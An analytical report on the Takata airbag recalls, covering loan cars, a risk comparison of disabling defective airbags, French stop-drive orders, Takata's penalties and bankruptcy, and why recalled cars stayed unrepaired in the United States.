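Honda provided about 3,000 loan and rental cars in October and early November 2014, according to Insurance Journal. That was about one for every 1,600 repairs it still had to do. Toyota would pay for a rental of up to 120 days if an owner in the humid region refused to have the airbag disabled. By 2019 it was paying $35 a day and required special approval for rentals longer than three days.

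Cost helps explain why carmakers did not offer loan cars to everyone. Renting a car for 120 days at $35 a day costs $4,200. Toyota's October 2014 recall covered 247,000 vehicles, so renting a replacement for each one for 120 days would have cost about $1 billion. Most owners would not have needed a rental for that long, but this was only one of many recalls.

Some owners later got loan cars by suing. Ford's 2018 class-action settlement, the seventh with a carmaker over the airbags, promised free loan cars during the wait and small payments for out-of-pocket expenses, according to Maring Law's *All You Need to Know About the Takata Airbag Recall*. Toyota had given its dealers a rental procedure in July 2017 for its own class-action settlement (Toyota). By then, the worst of the shortage had passed for many of the oldest cars.

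### A defective airbag or no airbag

NHTSA opposed disabling because only a small share of the airbags ruptured and a disconnected one gave no protection. Walker, who heads the foundation of a drivers' lobby, criticized this advice. The disagreement can be put as a comparison of two risks. For survival alone, disabling an airbag is better when:

p × h > b

Here p is the chance that the inflator ruptures in a deployment, h is the chance that a rupture kills, and b is the chance that a working airbag saves a life in that deployment. An airbag that ruptures probably saves nobody, so a more exact condition is:

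p × h > (1 − p) × b

The two conditions are nearly the same unless p is large.

Laboratory tests provide p, and NHTSA's 2015 order puts h at one in ten among drivers whose inflator ruptured. The agency's advice to owners did not include a value for b, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose a country has 200 million frontal airbags, five in every 1,000 deploy each year, and they save 2,500 lives a year. That makes 1 million deployments a year and gives b = 0.25 percent. These inputs are invented, but the last is compatible with a French government report. *Mission relative aux véhicules équipés d'airbags de la marque Takata* (Auverlot and Ledenvic, 2025) credits airbags with saving thousands of lives a year.

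The table gives the expected results of 100,000 deployments.

| Inflators | p | Killed by ruptures | Saved by working airbags | Better for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types tested by May 2016 | 0.27% | 27 | 249 | keep the airbag on |
| Average, most humid zone | 0.58% | 58 | 249 | keep the airbag on |
| One passenger-side type in a small car, most humid zone | 6.3% | 630 | 234 | disable it |
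| PSPI-L (passenger side), one model, Broward County | 8.5% | 850 | 229 | disable it |
| Honda and Acura driver-side inflators, 2001–2003 | up to 50% | up to 5,000 | 125 or more | disable it, if p is near 50% |

The two choices are equally good when p is about 2.4 percent. If b were half as large, the break-even point would be about 1.2 percent. For the average tested inflator, keeping the airbag on would be worse only if working airbags saved fewer than about 27 lives per 100,000 deployments.

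The value of h is more doubtful. NHTSA counted only incidents in which a rupture had allegedly killed or injured someone, and leaving out the harmless ruptures makes h too high. French figures, however, give a higher value. J2R Auto's *Airbags défectueux* reports that the transport ministry had recorded 12 deaths in 29 accidents by February 2025, or 41 percent. French officials may have heard mainly about the worst accidents. But if h were 41 percent, the break-even value of p would fall to about 0.6 percent, almost exactly the average for the most humid American zone.

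For passengers, h is hardly known. By October 30, 2015, NHTSA had confirmed 99 incidents in the United States, seven of which killed the driver. If one in ten of the drivers involved died, roughly 70 incidents involved drivers and 30 involved passengers, none of whom died. With only 30 cases, the true death rate for passengers could have been anywhere from near zero to about one in ten. The two passenger-side rows may therefore overstate the case for disabling.

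The values of p and b also vary. The tested inflators came from cars that owners had already brought in, so p would have been higher for inflators that stayed in use for several more years and lower for newer ones. Rosekind's assurance that airbags deployed correctly "more often than not" strictly means only that p is below 50 percent, which is of little help. An airbag saves more lives in severe crashes than in minor ones, so b depends on the severity of the crash.

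The calculation counts only deaths. Ruptures also injure people, and working airbags prevent injuries, but NHTSA's advice doesn't provide a way to compare the two. Including injuries could change the result in either direction.

NHTSA's advice was therefore sound for most drivers. Its exception for passenger airbags in the humid region also made sense for some small cars, but it was crude. Toyota's offer covered both Corollas and Tundra pickups, although later tests of one passenger-side type suggest the risk was much lower in full-size pickups.

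Not driving was the best option for owners of the most dangerous Hondas and Acuras. At five deployments per 1,000 airbags a year, a driver's yearly risk of dying from a rupture in these cars was up to 1 in 4,000. The risk was about 1 in 345,000 with an average inflator in the most humid zone. An owner with that lower risk could reasonably keep driving to work, especially if the alternative was losing a job.

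### Sales of unrepaired cars

Dealers continued to sell used cars with open Takata recalls. AutoNation, a large American dealer group, had refused to sell any used car with an open recall but dropped the policy in late 2016. It cited the lack of Takata parts, according to Meier's *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs* (2016). At the time, dealers had replaced only about a quarter of the recalled inflators.

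AutoNation's ban had kept the cars it took in off the road, but the company could not repair them without parts, and they lost value on its lots. Owners could also still sell their cars to another dealer or a private buyer. Dropping the ban meant that more people would buy a car with a defective inflator, some of them probably without understanding the risk.

In June 2015, Toyota dealers had to replace the passenger inflator in any affected used car before handing it over. By August 2019, Toyota allowed them to deliver a car covered by the recall outside the humid region without the repair if no part was available and they told the buyer about the recall. They could not sell such a car as a Toyota Certified Used Vehicle. The dealer had to record the buyer's details on a disclosure form so that someone could call when the part arrived. This was sensible because a recall letter sent to the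 previous owner may never reach the new one.

The rule still mattered in 2019, when most parts were plentiful. That August, Toyota suspended repairs of 2005 to 2008 Corolla Matrix cars until mid-November. In 2024, Toyota still required cars covered by the humid-region recall to be repaired before delivery.

Like Toyota, other carmakers were still selling new cars with PSAN inflators that they would later have to recall. NHTSA's list of vehicles under current and future recalls, as it stood in January 2017, also included 2017 models of the Mercedes-Benz E-Class coupe, the Volkswagen CC and the Audi TT. Before NHTSA published the list in December 2016, a buyer who searched for open recalls on one of these cars would probably have found nothing about its inflators.

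New cars with Takata inflators posed little risk at first, but each sale added at least one more inflator to replace later. In Europe, some carmakers kept fitting Takata airbags until 2019, according to Auverlot and Ledenvic. Until its bankruptcy, Takata had assured European carmakers that the ruptures in the United States came from faults at its Mexican plant and that its German plant was more automated.

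### Stop-drive orders in France

A stop-drive order tells owners not to use their car until a garage has replaced the airbag. Citroën, a Stellantis brand, issued several for its C3 and DS3 models as its view of the risk changed.

| Date | Cars affected | Area and age |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | about 530,000, including 246,000 in France | southern Europe and North Africa; built 2009–2019 |
| February 17, 2025 | 236,900 | northern France; registered 2008–2013 |
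| June 2025 | 441,000, including 82,000 in France | all remaining cars in Europe, of any year |

The French figures add up to about 565,000 cars. Across all makes, 2.5 million vehicles in France were under recall for their Takata airbags by mid-June 2025, and 1.7 million of them were under a stop-drive order.

Citroën did not have enough airbags when it first told drivers to stop using their cars. Thousands of drivers could not use their cars for several weeks in 2024, according to newmobility.news' *Citroën's airbag nightmare continues* (2025). Owners needed a code to order a new airbag, and some still had not received it several weeks after the campaign began, according to a member of parliament's question published by the Assemblée nationale.

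By early October 2024, about six months after the campaign began, garages had repaired 114,000 of the 246,000 French cars. At that pace, repairing the remaining 132,000 would have taken another seven months. Stellantis doubled airbag production at a subcontractor's plant, and another 90,000 cars were due for repair soon, according to J2R Auto's *Airbags*. Some owners had not responded to the recall, so not all of the 132,000 were waiting for parts.

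The order was hard on people who depended on their cars. In another question in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy described owners who could not get to work or to medical appointments, and dealers who had too few repair slots, courtesy cars and airbags. In a third, a deputy from the rural Ariège department said that residents had little public transport (Assemblée nationale). The deputy asked for a law to make manufacturers pay for towing, because owners who obeyed the order could not drive to the garage.

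The February 2025 order extended the stop-drive north of a line through Lyon and Clermont-Ferrand after tests found chemical deterioration in the airbags. A renewed shortage of replacement airbags made the start somewhat chaotic, according to newmobility.news' *Citroën calls for immediate ‘stop drive’ of 441,000 C3 and DS3 cars* (2025).

The benefit of such an order is difficult to estimate. Parking all 236,900 cars for six months would have avoided about 590 deployments, at the same assumed rate of five per 1,000 cars a year. With the average American rupture rate of 0.27 percent and a one-in-ten chance of death, this would have prevented 0.16 deaths. With the 6.3 percent rupture rate measured in one small American car and the French death rate of 41 percent, it would have prevented about 15. Of the 12 deaths recorded in France by then, 11 had occurred in the hotter overseas territories,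 so the lower end seems more plausible for the north.

Citroën recalled cars built from 2014 onward but, unlike with older cars, at first let owners keep driving them. A Stellantis spokesman said this was because the company's analyses showed no risk of degradation in cars built after 2013. Then an airbag killed the driver of a 2014 C3 in eastern France. The Connexion's *More Citroën cars in France issued with ‘stop drive’ orders* reported that transport minister Philippe Tabarot asked Citroën to extend the stop-drive order to every recalled C3 and DS3. The Brussels Times' *Citroën calls for grounding of all C3, DS3 vehicles* reported that the company did so across Europe, partly to speed up repairs.

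A stop-drive order might not have saved that driver. Citroën had reportedly sent a recall letter in May 2025, but it went to the wrong address, and a letter with a stronger warning could have gone there too.

In July, Auverlot and Ledenvic recommended that France set deadlines after which a recall for a serious risk would become a stop-drive order, and ban the resale of cars under such an order. MotorsActu has since reported that affected French owners must receive a replacement vehicle, which NHTSA had no power to require for American owners.

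## Keeping Takata in business to make the parts

Carmakers and NHTSA needed Takata even though it was responsible for the defect. It made many of the replacement inflators and assembled kits from its competitors' inflators, so a sudden collapse would have delayed repairs. This dependence affected how quickly Takata had to stop selling PSAN inflators, how carmakers treated it in bankruptcy, and which operations it kept. The dependence did not save Takata, which pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 and sold most of its business the following year.

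### What a sudden collapse would have cost

Scott E. Caudill, chief operating officer of Takata's US subsidiary, TK Holdings, told the bankruptcy court in a sworn statement that Takata had produced more than 63 million replacement kits by June 2017 (*Declaration of Scott E. Caudill in Support of Debtors' Chapter 11 Petitions*, 2017). That was about half of the 124 million inflators that carmakers had recalled or were due to recall worldwide. He warned that a liquidation would put the supply of replacement parts "at significant risk."

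A rough estimate of the loss can start from the monthly output that Takata planned for October 2015:

kits lost = 850,000 × a + 1.9 million × b

Here a is the number of months until other companies could replace Takata's own inflators, and b is the number of months until someone else could assemble kits from the competitors' inflators. Toyota had estimated a at a year or more. Caudill estimated that choosing and certifying a new supplier would take 18 to 24 months. The values of b are invented.

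| Months to replace Takata's inflators (a) | Months to move the assembly (b) | Kits lost | Equivalent at 2.8 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 million | 4 months of output |
| 18 | 3 | 21 million | 7.5 months |
| 24 | 6 | 32 million | 11 months |

The higher figures are probably too pessimistic. Competitors had already adapted inflators for many Takata modules by late 2015, so they could have made more of those without starting again. But even the lowest figure is more than twice the number of inflators that American dealers had replaced by then.

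Carmakers also needed Takata for new cars. It was almost always the only manufacturer of the parts it sold them, and many car factories relied on daily or weekly deliveries. Caudill warned that a disruption could stop production of many of the largest vehicle lines in North America. Airbags made up only 36 percent of Takata's sales, and seat belts made up almost as much. Carmakers would therefore have had good reason to keep the company running even if it had made no replacement inflators.

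### The 2015 penalty and the end of PSAN sales

NHTSA's *Consent Order* of November 2015 set a civil penalty of $200 million, which NHTSA (2015) called the largest it had ever imposed. But Takata had to pay only $70 million of this unconditionally, in six installments ending in October 2020. It would owe up to $60 million more, at $10 million for each deadline it missed in phasing out certain PSAN inflators. It could owe the remaining $70 million if it signed new contracts for PSAN inflators or had committed violations that NHTSA did not yet know about. By June 2017 Takata had paid $20 million.

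The Center for Auto Safety argued in its *CAS Statement on Takata Consent Decree and Fine* (2015) that the penalty did not fit the culpability of Takata and Honda, and that Takata deserved criminal penalties. The amount was partly due to the law, which limited NHTSA to $35 million for a related series of violations. A much larger penalty would have required the agency to prove many separate series. NHTSA justified the amount by citing Takata's cooperation, its dismissal of certain employees and the cost of its other obligations under the order. It did not cite a need to keep Takata solvent, although spreading the payments over almost five years certainly made them easier to afford.

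The timetable for ending PSAN sales is better evidence that customers still needed Takata. NHTSA said it lacked confidence in the long-term performance of these inflators, particularly those without a desiccant, but it let Takata keep supplying them under existing contracts. The table shows what share of Takata's US supply could still be PSAN inflators without a desiccant.

| Deadline | Driver inflators | Passenger and side inflators |
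|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | under 50% | no limit |
| End of 2016 | under 10% | under 50% |
| End of 2017 | none | under 10% |
| End of 2018 | none | none |

NHTSA could allow small exceptions for service parts after the final deadlines. Takata could also keep selling inflators with a desiccant under its existing contracts, unless NHTSA later ordered it to stop.

For recall repairs, the gradual timetable was sensible because a new inflator of the old design was much safer than an aged one. That argument doesn't apply to new cars, whose buyers received an inflator that would itself need replacing. According to the order, Takata agreed to the timetable "considering the commercial needs of its customers." NHTSA could have set an earlier deadline for new cars than for remedy parts, but carmakers might then have had to stop building some models until another supplier was ready.

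Takata certified that it had met the first deadlines. TK Holdings (2016) reported that, at the end of 2015, less than half of its US driver inflators used PSAN without a desiccant. A year later, TK Holdings (2017) put the share at less than 10 percent. So Takata stopped relying on the old design fairly quickly for driver inflators, but took longer for passenger inflators.

### The guilty plea

On February 27, 2017, Takata pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*, the company gave its customers false and manipulated test data from 2000 to 2015 and continued to withhold accurate data after inflators had started to injure and kill people. In addition to the penalties, the court imposed three years' probation and an outside compliance monitor.

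Most of the $1 billion went to carmakers:

| Recipient | Amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| US government, as a fine | $25 million | before the bankruptcy |
| People injured by the airbags who had not yet settled | $125 million | before the bankruptcy |
| Carmakers, for recall and replacement costs | $850 million | within five days of the sale of the company |

The fine could have been as much as $1.5 billion, sixty times the actual fine. Judge George Caram Steeh thought a fine that large would probably put Takata out of business, according to an Associated Press report quoted in NPR's *Takata Pleads Guilty In Air Bag Scheme*. He said the company's destruction "would probably be a fair outcome" but would not help victims get paid.

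The size of the fine is the strongest evidence of leniency, but the judge's stated reason for it was to leave money for compensation, not to protect the supply of inflators. Takata could not pay everyone with a claim. It lost about $734 million in the year to March 2017 and owed carmakers billions for recall costs. A larger fine would largely have taken money from carmakers and injured people.

The payment schedule also gave Takata time to find a buyer. If carmakers had not received the $850 million by March 4, 2018, prosecutors could have withdrawn the plea agreement and brought further charges against Takata's companies. The sale closed in April, about five weeks after the deadline, so prosecutors apparently allowed more time.

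### How carmakers kept Takata running

Takata started looking for a buyer or investor in early 2016. Fourteen carmakers that had bought about 90 percent of its PSAN inflators formed a group to negotiate with it. They had power over Takata because they were its customers and its largest creditors. Each carmaker could protect itself by moving its orders to another supplier or refusing to pay its bills, but if they all did so, Takata would fail before any of them had secured enough parts.

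Groups of this kind are well established in the car industry. American Bankruptcy Institute (2018) describes how customers of a failing supplier agree not to move their business for a set period unless the supplier defaults. They share the burden so that one carmaker does not subsidize another's production.

In Takata's case, the carmakers agreed in principle to four kinds of support, according to Caudill:

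- They would pay their bills faster.
- They would not deduct the money Takata owed them from those bills. Since Takata owed them billions for the recalls, such deductions could have left it with almost no income.
- They would limit how much business they moved to other suppliers.
- They would commit to buying inventory.

Carrier Management reported that the faster payments and the waived deductions would provide up to $400 million during the bankruptcy. In return, Takata gave the carmakers access to its plants to protect their supply. Gardner Business Media's *Takata Files for Bankruptcy in U.S., Japan* also reported a credit line of 25 billion yen (about $225 million) from Sumitomo Mitsui Banking.

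Caudill had an interest in persuading the court to keep Takata open, but the carmakers' financial support makes his warning about liquidation more credible. They would hardly have offered such support to a supplier they could easily replace. Their support does not show how much they were worried about remedy parts and how much about seat belts and airbags for new cars.

NHTSA wanted carmakers to find more sources of replacement inflators. The agreement to limit moves to other suppliers would have worked against this if it covered those parts.

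Takata filed for bankruptcy before it had a signed sale agreement because it was running short of cash and its suppliers were reacting to news of the coming filing. Two days later, the court approved the arrangements with carmakers (JD Supra, 2017). It also provisionally allowed Takata to pay critical suppliers that agreed to keep delivering on their usual terms. Without these deliveries, Takata could have run out of materials.

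### The sale and the separate PSAN business

Key Safety Systems, a Michigan company with a Chinese owner, agreed to buy almost all of Takata except the PSAN operations for $1.588 billion. According to Fortune (2017), the deal took 16 months to negotiate, and the buyer planned to keep substantially all of Takata's 60,000 employees. AftermarketNews reported that the definitive agreement kept the same price and still excluded PSAN inflators. Gardner Business Media's *U.S. Court Approves Takata Bankruptcy Exit Plan* then reported that court approval had cleared the way for the sale.

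Because the sale left out the PSAN operations, Key Safety Systems could take over the seat belts, steering wheels and other airbag work without acquiring a business that faced enormous claims. Carmakers also had to indemnify the buyer against certain claims related to PSAN inflators.

A reorganized Takata kept the PSAN operations, mainly to supply the carmakers that still needed these inflators, including for recalls. Davis Polk's *Advice to Volkswagen on the global restructuring of Takata*, from the carmaker's lawyers, describes the arrangement as a trust that would produce replacement kits for certain carmakers. The planned end date depended on both the recall orders and the sales contracts:

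end of production = the later of A and (the earlier of B and C)

A is the date when recall orders no longer require PSAN inflators, B is five years after the bankruptcy plan takes effect, and C is the date when contracts with the supporting carmakers no longer require PSAN inflators. The plan took effect on April 10, 2018, so carmakers could rely on their contracts until April 2023 at most, but production for recalls had no fixed end date.

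Takata expected to finish earlier. *Takata Files for Bankruptcy, Recall Repairs to Continue* reported that the company planned to produce inflators through 2020 and then wind down the business. Takata made the last interim remedies in March 2018, just before the reorganized company took over, so the inflators the new company made probably contained a desiccant.

Takata also had to store and dispose of the old inflators that dealers removed. These contained explosives, and investigators and people suing Takata still needed some of them as evidence. NHTSA's *Amendment to the February 25, 2015 Preservation Order and Testing Control Plan*, issued in April 2018, cut the share Takata had to set aside from 10 percent to 5 percent and let it dispose of more of the rest. Carmakers could agree to keep using Takata for storage and disposal or make their own arrangements.

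Some of the bankruptcy administration has lasted much longer than the planned production. ElevenFlo, which summarizes bankruptcy filings, reported that the cases were still open in 2026 and that Takata's Mexican subsidiary paid out $4.3 million in the first quarter.

Carmakers bore most of the cost of the recalls. Many of their contracts entitled them to reimbursement from Takata, but the $850 million came to only about $7 for each of the 124 million inflators. After that payment, $738 million of the purchase price remained, before any adjustments, for all other claims and costs, including claims from injured people. The plan set up a fund for injured people, and the fund's trustee appealed to the states in December 2026.

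### Did being needed protect Takata?

Takata's importance as a supplier gave it more time but did not spare it punishment. NHTSA let it sell PSAN inflators for up to three more years, and carmakers helped it stay open until the sale. But prosecutors still obtained a fraud conviction, and the company lost most of its business.

Carmakers were also becoming less dependent on Takata. Competitors already supplied most of the replacement inflators by late 2015. Carmakers were moving future orders elsewhere, and Caudill listed this shift among the causes of the bankruptcy. Takata would probably have kept more of those orders if carmakers had been unable to replace it.

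The supply of parts could be protected without protecting Takata's owners. The founding Takada family still held a majority of the shares when the company filed for bankruptcy, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange then announced it would delist the stock. Creditors are paid before shareholders, and Takata's recall debts exceeded the value of the whole business, so the family probably lost nearly all of its investment.

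In January 2017 the U.S. Department of Justice announced wire fraud and conspiracy charges against three Takata executives, but chairman Shigehisa Takada was still in charge when the company filed for bankruptcy that June. He told reporters that Takata had needed a way to keep supplying its products, and that he would leave once Key Safety Systems had taken over and operations were running smoothly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata files for bankruptcy following air bag recalls and lawsuits* (2017). Continuity may have helped during the sale, but the factories could have stayed open without him. His family's majority stake is at least as likely to explain why he stayed so long.

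## What slowed repairs once parts were available

By 2018 most American owners could probably get a replacement inflator if they asked for one, but millions of recalled inflators stayed in use for years. Carmakers had lost track of many owners, because old cars change hands often. Other owners ignored the letters or could not spare the time for a repair. The United States relied mainly on persuasion, and at least 4.8 million vehicles still had a defective inflator in 2026. Australia had a compulsory recall, backed by the threat of cancelled registrations, and its car industry reported that the recall was more than 99.9 percent complete.

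### The backlog from 2015 to 2026

The table combines NHTSA's counts with those of John Buretta, the Independent Monitor. The November 2017 figures come from an Associated Press report on the Monitor's findings. Some entries were calculated by subtraction.

| Date | Inflators recalled | Repaired or accounted for | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 23.4 million | 5.3 million | 18.1 million |
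| December 2016 | 46 million | 12.5 million | 33.5 million |
| November 2017 | 43.1 million | 24.6 million | 18.5 million |
| October 2018 | about 50 million | about 33 million | 16.7 million |
| January 2020 | 56 to 61 million | 40 to 45 million | 15.9 million |
| January 2021 | about 67 million | about 50 million | about 17 million |
| 2026 | about 67 million | no count | 4.8 million to over 6 million vehicles |

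The backlog was almost as large in January 2021 as in October 2015, although dealers had replaced about 36 million inflators in between. New recalls added inflators to the backlog about as fast as dealers replaced them.

The figures do not all count the same thing. The 24.6 million inflators that AP described as replaced by November 2017 probably included some in scrapped, stolen or exported cars. According to *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2018), the 7.2 million repairs made over the following year were 28 percent of all repairs to date. That implies about 26 million repairs by late 2018 and fewer than 19 million a year earlier.

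The 50 million counted by January 2021 included such cars. Dealers had completed more than 36 million repairs by January 2020, and NHTSA counted nearly 5 million more that year, for a total of about 41 million. The other 9 million or so, nearly one in five, were in cars that carmakers had accounted for in other ways. It makes sense to remove scrapped cars from the backlog because they no longer endanger drivers, but doing so also raises the completion rate as cars wear out, even if nobody repairs them.

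About 6 million of the 17 million inflators outstanding in January 2021 were in General Motors vehicles. NHTSA had rejected the company's petitions only in November 2020, and the repair campaigns had not started. Buretta's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020), published that December, excluded these vehicles from its 79 percent completion rate for Priority Groups 1 to 10.

The 2026 figures count vehicles, so they cannot simply extend the series. The lower figure is from CARFAX. The higher one is from *Drivers Urged to Exercise Caution This Thanksgiving* (Cox, 2026), a press release by a consumer advocate who has written a book about the airbags. Cox attributes the figure to NHTSA. According to Carrier Management, CARFAX's count fell by nearly 750,000 in the year to April 2025. At that pace, even 4.8 million vehicles would take more than six years to clear.

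### When supply stopped being the main limit

NHTSA's parts deadlines, which ran from March 2016 for Group 1 to September 2020 for Group 12, are the best guide to when parts became sufficient. They give only approximate dates, because some carmakers got extensions and none had to have a part for every car.

In May 2019, one carmaker had people call its dealers and try to book a Takata repair. Buretta's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (January 2020) reports that 80 percent of the dealers offered an appointment within two weeks and parts within seven days. The carmaker complained, and by August 96 percent could promise parts within seven days. So most of the remaining delays were short enough for a carmaker to fix by pressing its dealers. Exceptions included the Corolla Matrix, whose repairs Toyota suspended that same month.

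Several other facts suggest that supply was no longer the main limit by then:

- Parts for Groups 1 to 3 were due by the end of 2016, but none of the twelve carmakers involved met the target of repairing all these cars by the end of 2017, according to NHTSA. Completion was still only a little over 80 percent in December 2020. If an inflator recalled in May 2015 was still in its car at that point, the shortage could explain at most about 19 of the 67 months.
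- Repairs hardly sped up when parts became plentiful. Dealers replaced about 0.5 million inflators a month between October 2015 and December 2016, and about 0.6 million a month in 2018 and 2019.
- Recalls of older cars usually stall even without a shortage on this scale. Buretta found that most never reach 60 percent completion. After 18 months, the Takata campaigns had completion rates 120 to 200 percent higher than other recalls of similarly aged cars.
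- Repairs rose sharply after carmakers sent better letters. That could not have happened if dealers had had no parts to fit.

Other recalls are less comparable than they seem because few involved defects as deadly or as well publicized. But a parts shortage seems unlikely to explain the delay in repairing the last fifth of vehicles in Groups 1 to 3.

For the recall as a whole, the parts shortage mattered more. It explains much of the delay up to the end of 2016 and was one reason NHTSA spread the later recalls over several years. It also slowed repairs indirectly, because some owners sold their cars while waiting for the part.

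### Owners whom carmakers could not find

Carmakers traditionally take owners' addresses from state vehicle registrations. According to Buretta, these records are good enough to get a recall to 50 or 60 percent completion if the recall letters are clear. The cars still unrepaired at that point are mostly old ones that have changed hands several times.

In 2018 the Monitor's team went door to door in Houston and South Florida to find the owners of older recalled cars. Nearly half of the registration records did not identify the right owner. In 80 percent of these cases the listed owner had sold the car, and in the rest the owner had moved.

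Between 20 and 30 percent of the ownership records for unrepaired older cars change every year. If c is the share that changes each year and nobody updates the list, the share still correct after t years is roughly:

A = (1 − c)^t

Half the list is then out of date within two to three years. At that rate, 30 to 43 percent of the records would have changed in the 19 months between the May 2015 recalls and the last parts deadline for Groups 1 to 3. That estimate is probably too high for the recall as a whole, because the cars that remain unrepaired longest also change hands most. Still, a shortage can make a recall harder to finish even after the parts arrive, because records go out of date during the wait.

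By 2020, many carmakers were buying fresh registration data to update their lists every month or quarter, but about half of the records for cars still unrepaired were wrong. One reason is that after an insurer takes the title to a damaged car, resellers can pass the car on up to four times before a motor vehicle department records a new owner. Carmakers therefore also bought data from repair shops, auto parts stores, insurers and license plate cameras. In the Monitor's home visits, these sources identified the right owner up to 45 percent of the time when the registration was wrong.

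Carmakers that used several data sources and updated them often had a repair rate for Group 1 to 3 inflators 23 percentage points higher than the others. Better data may not explain the whole difference, since those carmakers were probably also more diligent in other ways.

Dealers sometimes failed to repair recalled cars that were brought to them. One driver injured by a Honda Civic's airbag in a 2013 crash had taken the car to a Honda dealer three times since its 2010 recall. Nobody there told her about the defect, and the post office had returned Honda's letter as undeliverable, according to Insurance Journal's *Honda* (2014). Six years later, Buretta still found that dealers sometimes failed to check for an open recall or to mention it. One carmaker had started punishing such dealers by reducing their benefits on parts and restricting their warranty work.

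### Why owners did not respond

Many owners received a letter and threw it away. In July 2018 the Monitor's team held four focus groups and more than 20 interviews in Houston with people who had their cars repaired only after a home visit. Many did not remember any letter. Those who did often thought the airbag might merely fail to open, or that a seat belt would protect them. Few knew the metal canister could explode.

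Some recall letters looked like junk mail or a scam. Owners suspected that someone wanted to sell them unnecessary work, repossess the car or misuse their personal information. The word "inflator" confused people, and some Spanish speakers discarded letters because they were in English. This research included only owners who eventually agreed to a repair, so those who never agreed may have had different reasons.

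Completion rates in Phoenix suggest that language and income mattered. Across 13 carmakers, the rates ranged from 24 percent in some zip codes to 80 percent in others. The zip codes with low rates generally had lower incomes, more rented homes and fewer English speakers. A parts shortage is unlikely to explain such large differences within one city.

The repair took about an hour, but an owner could miss half a day's work to take the car to the dealer. In one survey of people with unrepaired cars, half were willing to travel no more than ten miles, and 38 percent would wait no more than two hours. Dealers often had only a few loan cars, so owners who needed one had to wait.

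One carmaker asked the owners it visited why they had not had the repair done:

| Reason | Share of owners |
|---|---|
| Did not understand that it was urgent | 29% |
| The car did not run | 29% |
| Did not use a dealer | 28% |
| Could not be without the car | 14% |

The cars that did not run are dangerous only if someone gets them running again. If other carmakers' unrepaired cars were similar, the backlog overstates the number of dangerous cars on the road.

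### Outreach that increased repairs

The Monitor and the carmakers tried many ways to reach these owners. The effects below come from Buretta's reports, except for the average for state letters, which comes from NHTSA.

| Method | Measured effect | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Home visits | 85% of the owners reached in the first pilot booked a repair | seven pilots in Houston and Fort Lauderdale by 2020 |
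| Repair at the owner's home or workplace | 11 percentage points more repairs than in a pilot without it | under 0.4% of all repairs by January 2020 |
| Letters with a state motor vehicle department's logo | repairs rose 219% on average | 18 states, over 6.5 million owners |
| Letters from insurers | 11 to 17 times the repairs expected from an ordinary letter | under 2% of one carmaker's unrepaired cars |
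| Notice during a required emissions test | nearly 54% had the repair done afterwards | one carmaker |
| Certified mail with the same message | repairs rose 250% | one carmaker |
| Photograph of an injured victim | repairs nearly doubled | one carmaker |
| Repair plans for business fleets | completion rose from about 30% to 98% in a year | one carmaker's fleet cars |

Most of these effects started from a low base. Postcards from dealers, for example, drew 540 percent more responses than standard postcards, but the response rate was still below 3 percent. Even after a state letter tripled repairs in Arkansas, dealers there replaced at most 30 of every 1,000 outstanding inflators in each reporting period. The 85 percent figure for home visits covers only the owners the team reached. Since nearly half of the registration records in later visits were wrong, a single round of visits would probably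 book repairs for less than half of the cars on the list.

Buretta was reporting on methods that the Monitor's own team had recommended, and most of the tests had no randomly chosen control group. The evidence for state letters is better than most, because Buretta compared repairs in Arkansas and Ohio, which sent letters, with repairs in states in the same climate zone that did not. Letters from a local water district in Compton, California, had a similar effect. Repair rates in Compton were more than three times those in the rest of the state.

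The sender of the message seems to matter. Owners who distrusted a carmaker's mailing were more willing to believe a state agency or their insurer, and insurers also tend to have current addresses.

Repairing cars at the owner's home was popular but remained rare. In the Monitor's home visits, owners chose it for 75 percent of completed repairs when it was available. Offering it also led more people to visit a dealer, possibly because they took the offer as a sign that the danger was serious. But in early 2020 the service could reach at most 20 percent of the remaining owners. Outside contractors covered only certain regions, and dealers wanted to be paid enough to cover the cost of sending a technician. By the end of that year, only two carmakers had offered it on a large scale through their dealers.

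This shortage of technicians and loan cars was also a supply problem, though not one that more inflators could solve.

### Do-not-drive warnings in the United States

After NHTSA's 2016 warning about certain Hondas and Acuras, Ford and Mazda told the owners of some pickups from 2006 not to drive them. In November 2022 Stellantis warned the owners of 276,000 older vehicles. Ford issued another warning in August 2024, for some GTs, Mustangs and Rangers (Gauthier, 2024, *Ford GT, Mustang, And Ranger Hit With Do Not Drive Order*).

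Strong warnings backed by enough outreach can get cars repaired quickly. One carmaker sent some of its Group 4 owners a "Do Not Drive" message and five brightly colored postcards on five consecutive days. After ten months of intensive outreach, the repair completion rate reached 83 percent, more than twelve times its starting level. Over six months, the rate rose almost four times as much as it did for cars of the same model and year whose owners did not get this treatment. Another do-not-drive group reached 87 percent in 21 months. Neither result shows how much a warning would achieve without the extra mailings.

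In February 2026 Stellantis extended its warning to all its remaining unrepaired vehicles, about 225,000 from model years 2003 to 2016. The Independent's *Urgent ‘do not drive’ warning issued to owners of 225,000 older vehicles* says the company had repaired more than 6.6 million vehicles, or about 95 percent. EconoTimes, citing NHTSA's notice, says the 6.6 million were inflators, which fits the other numbers better. If 6.6 million inflators were 95 percent of the total, about 350,000 were left, or roughly 1.5 for each unrepaired vehicle. If the 6.6 million were vehicles, the completion rate would be nearly 97 percent rather than 95.

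Stellantis had recalled these cars more than a decade earlier, so their owners had missed or ignored many letters. Another warning sent to the same addresses will again fail to reach many of these owners.

### Making the repair compulsory

A government can also refuse to let an unrepaired car on the road. The owner then has to get the car repaired to keep using it legally, even if the carmaker has the wrong address.

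Australia's compulsory recall covered 3.06 million cars, and the recall notice ended on December 31, 2020. State and territory governments could cancel the registration of unrepaired cars. According to CarAdvice's *Takata airbag crisis*, the Federal Chamber of Automotive Industries, which represents the carmakers, put completion at more than 99.9 percent, leaving about 3,000 cars at most. In the United States, completion for Groups 1 to 10 was 79 percent in December 2020.

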